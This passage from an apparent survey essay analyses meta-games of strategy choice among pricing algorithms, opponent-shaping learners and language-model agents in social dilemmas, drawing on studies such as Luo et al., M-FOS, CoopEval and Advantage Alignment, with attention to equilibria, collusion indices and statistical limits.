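Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis under other conditions. The table below shows the maximum-entropy equilibria and the collusion index implied by whole-run payoffs. The published payoffs have only two decimals, so each index could be off by a few percentage points.

| Game | Equilibrium strategies | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of 1 and 1, 10,000 rounds | 49% naive and fast, 51% robust | 35% |
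| Costs of 0.8 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds | 53% robust and slow, the rest naive or less collusive | 20% |
| Costs of 1 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds | High-cost seller: robust or naive, both slow. Low-cost seller: less collusive, mostly slow | 28% |
| Costs of 1 and 1, 3,000 rounds | 83% robust and slow, 17% less collusive and fast | 19% |
| Costs of 1 and 1, 10,000 rounds, with a choice of starting values | Robust, with lower starting values | 24% |

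Luo and colleagues say that collusion no longer persists when costs are unequal, because the low-cost seller has more to gain from undercutting. Judging by profits over the whole run, the change appears smaller, from 35% to 28%. Most of the remaining gain goes to the low-cost seller, which earns about 0.05 more than under competition, compared with 0.02 for its rival.

Luo and colleagues contrast their result with a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, which found an index of 75.9% even when one seller's cost was twice the other's. Both sellers in that study used the same algorithm with the same settings, and Luo and colleagues attribute the difference in results to letting each seller choose its strategy. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of that choice, because Calvano's agents had learned together over a very long period, while Luo's met unfamiliar rivals for 10,000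 rounds.

Unequal costs may not reduce collusion in every market. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) studied firms that choose quantities instead of prices and found that learning algorithms competed less when the firms were very unequal.

Shorter games favour robust policies because there is less time to recover from being exploited. An agent's starting values also matter because they affect how much it explores. If they are high, as if full collusion were achievable, its profits fall short of them and it tries other prices. It explores less when they are low, since profits can more easily match them. When sellers could choose between high and intermediate starting values, the only pure equilibria used robust policies with intermediate values, so the naive, fast-learning strategy with high values was no longer an equilibrium.

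### Other algorithms on the list

Luo and colleagues also tested the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which picks the price with the highest total of average past profit and a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. UCB agents colluded more than Q-learning agents. Two sellers using one of the equilibrium strategies earned 0.30 each over the whole run, an index of about 67%.

That analysis allowed only UCB strategies. Luo and colleagues then added the Q-learning agent with random starting values, which most trained Q-learning agents had exploited. The added agent appeared in both the pure and the mixed equilibria, with a 48% share in the mixed one. A strategy that looks poor within one family of algorithms can therefore be a good choice against another.

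The language-model experiments used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small models that predate OpenAI's GPT-6 series. They varied the history of earlier play and the strategic advice in the prompt. GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, so the main analysis covers six versions of GPT-5-mini, with four price levels and 50 rounds.

Two versions formed the equilibria. The first had a history of playing tit-for-tat and advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The second had a history against a robust Q-learning policy and no advice. Each earned 0.31 when paired with the other, while against its own copy the first earned 0.29 and the second 0.30. Luo and colleagues describe both as pure equilibria, but these averages support only the pairing of the two versions, since a seller facing its own copy would earn more by switching to the other version. With 40 runs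 per pairing, such small differences could be due to chance.

The version with the tit-for-tat history sometimes restored high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly raising its own price. A version with neither history nor advice charged the competitive price unless the game began at collusive prices.

### Learning to influence another learner

An agent can also learn how to take advantage of another agent's learning. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, train an agent called M-FOS to do this. One step of its meta-game is a complete episode of the underlying game:

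1. M-FOS observes the players' current policies, or their recent play if the policies are hidden.
2. It chooses its own policy for the next episode.
3. The players complete the episode, and M-FOS receives its total payoff as a reward.
4. The opponent updates its policy using its own learning rule.

M-FOS learns to maximise its reward over many episodes, so it can accept a loss now if that changes the opponent's behaviour in a way that earns it more reward later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it played tit-for-tat against a naive learner, which treats its opponent as fixed, until the learner had become cooperative enough. M-FOS then alternated between defection and a policy that gave it most of the benefit of cooperation.

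Lu and colleagues matched M-FOS with three other algorithms. LOLA anticipates the opponent's next learning step, and M-MAML learns a good starting policy. In this game, R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0. Each row shows what the four algorithms earn on average against one opponent:

| Opponent | M-FOS earns | Naive learner earns | LOLA earns | M-MAML earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −2.14 | −2.09 | −1.86 |
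| Naive learner | −0.51 | −1.98 | −1.30 | −1.25 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −1.52 | −1.09 | −1.15 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.17 |

M-FOS has the highest payoff in every row. If players chose among these four algorithms, the only equilibrium would be for both to use M-FOS, and they would earn almost as much as if they always cooperated.

However, the M-FOS column covers several agents. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each opponent, so a user would have to know the opponent's algorithm in advance. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training against another M-FOS agent produces reciprocity. The table also reports results from the better of two optimisation methods. With one of them, M-FOS did not exploit LOLA, and both earned about as much as they would from mutual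 cooperation.

The choice of algorithm can itself be a social dilemma. Lu and colleagues also tested a version of chicken in which a crash gives each player −100. Two naive learners earned about 0 each. LOLA earned 0.94 against a naive learner, which got −0.97, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. If players can choose only between these two algorithms, the meta-game is also a game of chicken, because each player does better with LOLA only if the other does not use it.

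### Unknown costs and later changes

Luo and colleagues assume that sellers know each other's costs, and they train the agents with those costs. They suggest extending the analysis to sellers who are unsure about their rivals, and their payoffs indicate why this could matter. For a seller with a cost of 1, the naive, fast strategy and the robust, slow one both earn about 0.28 against a naive, fast-learning rival with the same cost. Against a less collusive, slow-learning rival with a cost of 0.8, the naive strategy earns 0.17 and the robust one 0.19.

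A seller unsure of its rival's cost might therefore choose the robust strategy. If two sellers with costs of 1 both did so, they would each earn 0.24, which gives an index of only about 15%. The example is rough because Luo and colleagues trained separate policies for equal and unequal costs.

The meta-game also assumes that sellers keep the algorithms they choose for all 10,000 rounds. If sellers could change algorithms every month, each choice would be more like the one in the 3,000-round game, where there was less collusion. But being able to switch could also support collusion, because a seller could threaten to answer an aggressive algorithm with one of its own. To find out which effect is stronger, an analyst would need to add strategies that specify when to replace an algorithm and with which one.

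## Language-model agents as strategies

A strategy in a meta-game can also be a language model, a model with a particular prompt, a program that a model wrote, or a model trained further through play. Each definition of a strategy gives a different payoff table, because it determines what a player changes by switching and what stays fixed. If players can choose only models, for example, a misleading prompt affects every row and no player can switch away from it.

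### What a cooperation rate leaves out

Many tests of language models in social dilemmas count how often a model cooperates without measuring who would gain by replacing it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A policy's cooperation rate does not determine players' incentives. In the three-policy table, a reciprocator that meets each policy equally often cooperates in 70% of rounds. A defector earns only 1.4 per round against the reciprocator, but 3.8 against a player that cooperates at random 70% of the time.

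In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini's pattern resembles the policy of defecting only at the end, which makes mutual reciprocation unstable. To find out whether a Claude user would gain by switching to Gemini, an analyst would need both models' average payoffs against the same opponents. Affonso also played the models against each other, five times per pairing, so the public data could supply a rough table of these payoffs.

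### Choosing a model

*CoopEval*, published in April 2026, builds such tables for six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. It prompts every model to maximise its own points. The games are a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about sharing investment returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers can each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

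The models played each game once without any help, and again with mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. One version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners.
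- Mediation: players can let a mediator act for them under a rule that everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposes a rule, the models vote, and they then play under the winning proposal. The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* has payoffs R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay 2 to the cooperator. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperating is the dominant strategy.

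The table gives average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from replicator dynamics that started with equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal shares of each model | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
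| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation has no meta-game, because partners change every round and a payoff does not belong to any one combination of models.

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. A table of the other five would therefore show almost no greed or fear, even though the game's rules make it a social dilemma.

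The high scores after replicator dynamics have a similar limitation. All six models had the same instructions, and the list did not include an unconditional defector, which a user could easily create with a different prompt. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, and a run from equal shares does not show how large its basin of attraction is.

The models' ranking depends on the measure. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth by average payoff but tied for third by deviation rating. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when each model made up an equal share of the population, but the second-lowest after replicator dynamics.

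*CoopEval* also varied the probability of another round from 70% to 90% in the prisoner's dilemma. This made little difference under repetition, as expected, because a player whose partner never forgives a defection does best to cooperate whenever the probability is above 50%. But under reputation, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though they had less reason to.

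### Bargaining agents

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, studies a meta-game in which each player chooses an agent to negotiate over items that the two sides value differently. The available agents were nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rules. The researchers found the equilibria of the meta-game, measured each agent's regret relative to them, and used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. They also measured total welfare and envy-freeness, meaning that neither side would prefer the other's share to its own.

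OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, which might not have appeared in a table with only language models. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, so an agent's regret can partly depend on its prompt.

GPT-4o did well here but had the lowest average payoff of the six models in *CoopEval* under repetition, mediation and contracts. The two studies used different games, prompts and opponents, so each score describes GPT-4o only in that study's setting.

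Two parties' interests can also conflict when they choose models to bargain for them. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and 5,000 negotiation games. More capable agents raised the joint gains but also took more from weaker partners, so when one side upgrades its model, the other can end up worse off.

### Choosing a prompt

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play repeated dilemmas in English and Vietnamese. The prompt language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did.

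Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested the effect of wording in a game where contributing is sometimes a waste. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 50% and exactly 120 when it is above. When p is zero, a contribution reduces the player's own payoff and helps nobody.

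The original prompt described a "climate account" that had to reach its target, and it never stated the player's goal. A second prompt used neutral words. A third kept the neutral words and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player when p was zero and all six players used the same model:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and stated goal |
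|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Under the original prompt, a Claude Haiku 4.5 user would gain about 21 units by switching to GPT-5.6 Luna. If users can also choose the prompt, they could probably gain nearly as much by keeping Claude and adding a sentence that states the goal. A table with only one prompt leaves out that option, so it overstates the benefit of switching.

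The stated goal did not make most models weigh the size of the risk. With that prompt, Claude and Gemini each contributed about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution changed substantially, from 7.7 to 20.1 units. Strong risk aversion could explain contributing 20 units at 10% risk, but it could not explain contributing when there is no risk.

### Choosing a program

A model can also write down its whole strategy before the game. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then turned both models' descriptions into Python programs. Unlike the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, these could see their opponents' moves but not their code.

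The study used three prompt styles. The default explained the game and asked for a strategy. "Refine" also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its answer. "Prose" described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. There were 25 programs for each combination of attitude, prompt style and model, or 450 in total.

Players in the resulting meta-game choose an attitude, and each match uses a random program with that attitude. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If aggressive programs count as defectors and cooperative ones as cooperators, the average payoffs per round are:

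| Model and prompt | R | P | S | T | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 3.00 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | Stag hunt |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 2.99 | 2.20 | 2.53 | 2.57 | No dilemma |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 2.82 | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.29 | No dilemma |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | Stag hunt |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 2.86 | 1.87 | 2.10 | 2.18 | No dilemma |
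| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 2.64 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 2.24 | No dilemma |

No row contains greed, because most of the cooperative programs resembled tit-for-tat and retaliated against defection. Fear appears only with the default prompt. The prompt style therefore changes the type of game, even though the rules and the models stay the same.

These are averages over 25 programs. As with training algorithms, greed could reappear if users could pick a single program instead of an attitude.

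### Evolution among the programs

Willis and colleagues then put the attitudes under evolutionary pressure with a Moran process:

1. Twelve players each have one of the three attitudes, and everyone plays everyone else.
2. The process picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.
3. These steps repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

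They ran the process 100 times for each condition, starting with either four or eight aggressive players. In half of the conditions, every move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table shows how many of the 100 runs ended with only aggressive players:

| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 4 of 12 aggressive, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive, no noise | 8 of 12 aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
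| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |

If payoffs made no difference, about 33 runs would end this way from the first starting point and 67 from the second. Most of the actual numbers are lower, so aggression was usually a disadvantage.

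Noise generally increased the number of aggressive outcomes. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, since an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident. A simpler explanation, based on their payoff tables, is that noise made the attitudes' payoffs more alike and so gave chance a larger role. With ChatGPT-4o's refined programs and four players of each attitude, a cooperative player earned 13% more than an aggressive one without noise but only 5% more with it. Most of the results with noise are closer to 33 and 67, which is consistent with a larger role for chance. Some of the changes are too small to interpret, because a count from 100 runs has a standard error of up to five.

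### Training a model through play

Further training can change the strategy a model plays. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. With standard reinforcement learning, payoffs in all three games fell to the level agents get when they all act greedily. Agents trained this way could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily at its low reasoning setting.

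The alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent would expect on average. Standard training weights the action at time t by the agent's own advantage, Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

where Bₜ is the other agent's advantage, γ makes distant rounds count for less, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has been doing well, the sum in brackets is positive, and training favours actions that also benefit the other agent. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the other agent. The agent thereby learns to reward cooperation and punish greed.

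Piche and colleagues also froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a standard learner against it, which is a search for a best response. The learner failed to exploit the frozen agent and became cooperative instead. This is better evidence of robustness than a high payoff between two copies of the agent, although a stronger training method might still produce a learner that exploits it.

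A list of unmodified models therefore leaves out options that may earn more, and standard training tends to find the greedy ones.

### Copies of one model

When several players use the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. In the collective-risk game, Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six copies reached the target in only 2% of games, although all of those groups would have succeeded if every player had repeated its ninth-round contribution. One copy could also cause a group of more reliable agents to fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

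Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from such mixed groups to study which model would spread by imitation. In any one game, whoever contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group succeeds. If the whole population is a single group of six, players compare themselves only with others in the same game, as in the head-to-head version of α-Rank. Imitation then favours Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90%, the population produced by imitation reaches the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if a model is chosen at random.

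In a population of 30 that forms random groups, imitation favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. When a group fails, its members' payoffs now fall relative to those of players in other groups. The change from Qwen to Gemini already occurs with seven or eight players. It persists when the games are resampled, but the winner can change if imitation depends less on payoffs or if one of the five models is left out.

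### When a few models advise everyone

The usual meta-game assumes that one player can switch models while everyone else keeps theirs. But a company that updates its model changes the behaviour of all its users at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a meta-game whose players are the companies. Each company tells its clients what to do and wants to maximise their average payoff. Clients meet at random and always follow the advice.

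One of their examples is equivalent to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let p be a company's share of the clients in each of the two roles, and suppose that its only competitor tells everyone to defect. The company's clients then earn, on average:

| Company's advice | Average payoff | With p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 3p | 2.7 |
| Clients in one role cooperate, the others defect | 0.5 + 2p | 2.3 |
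| Everyone defects | 1 | 1.0 |

The best advice is to cooperate when the company's share is above 50%, because most of its clients then meet one another, and to defect when its share is below 25%. With shares of 90% and 10%, the only equilibrium is for the large company to advise cooperation and the small one to advise defection. The large company's clients earn 2.7 on average, while the small company's clients earn 4.6 by exploiting them.

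Neither company has regret in this outcome, but a client of the large one would gain 1.9 by moving to the small one. If enough clients moved, the large company would fall below a 50% share and no longer have a reason to advise cooperation. Shaki and colleagues keep the shares fixed and leave such moves for later work.

A large market share hurts a company in this dilemma but helps it in another of their examples, where players win by choosing the same action as the majority. Market share makes no difference if each company advises clients in only one role. Two clients of the same company then never meet, so the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

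If the companies interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can approximately sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, including the payoffs from everyone cooperating. This is hard to prove because companies see how clients behave but not who advised them, so they may notice a deviation without knowing who caused it. In the proof, the companies take turns under review, and the company under review makes occasional test moves at secret times. If another company deviates during a test, the combined change is larger than the reviewed company could have caused alone, which clears the reviewed company. If there are too many deviations without such evidence, the others punish the company under review.

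All of this is theoretical. The failures of Qwen3-235B show that copies can behave alike, but each copy responded separately to the same prompt and history, and no company coordinated them to raise their average payoff.

### Familiar games, new versions and few repetitions

The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in language models' training data, so the models may recall a well-known strategy instead of working one out. *CoopEval* therefore removes the game's name and uses neutral labels for the actions, as do Piche and colleagues. This may not be enough, since Willis and colleagues found that models still produced standard game-theoretic strategies when the prompt described a trade negotiation. In *CoopEval*, the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, but that could be because the game is simple rather than because it is familiar. To tell which, a researcher would need an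 unfamiliar game of similar difficulty.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Affonso found that the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a two-player table with six models, replacing one model changes 11 of the 36 cells. If a provider withdraws a model, nobody can run it against newer ones. Programs written by a model avoid this problem, because anyone with the code can still run them after the model is withdrawn.

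The number of match-ups also limits how often researchers can repeat each one. *CoopEval* collected more than 50,000 decisions but repeated each combination only three times. With three repetitions, the Hoeffding bound on the error for a two-player table of six models is wider than the range of payoffs. The study therefore relies on averages over many combinations, and a single cell gives little evidence about whether a user should switch models.

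The collective-risk study required about 187,000 model decisions for ten games per condition. Five models can fill six seats in 210 combinations, but the study covered only the 55 that contain one or two different models. These are enough for its imitation process, which, like α-Rank, assumes that newcomers are rare. In a market where users try several new models at once, the other 155 combinations would matter too.
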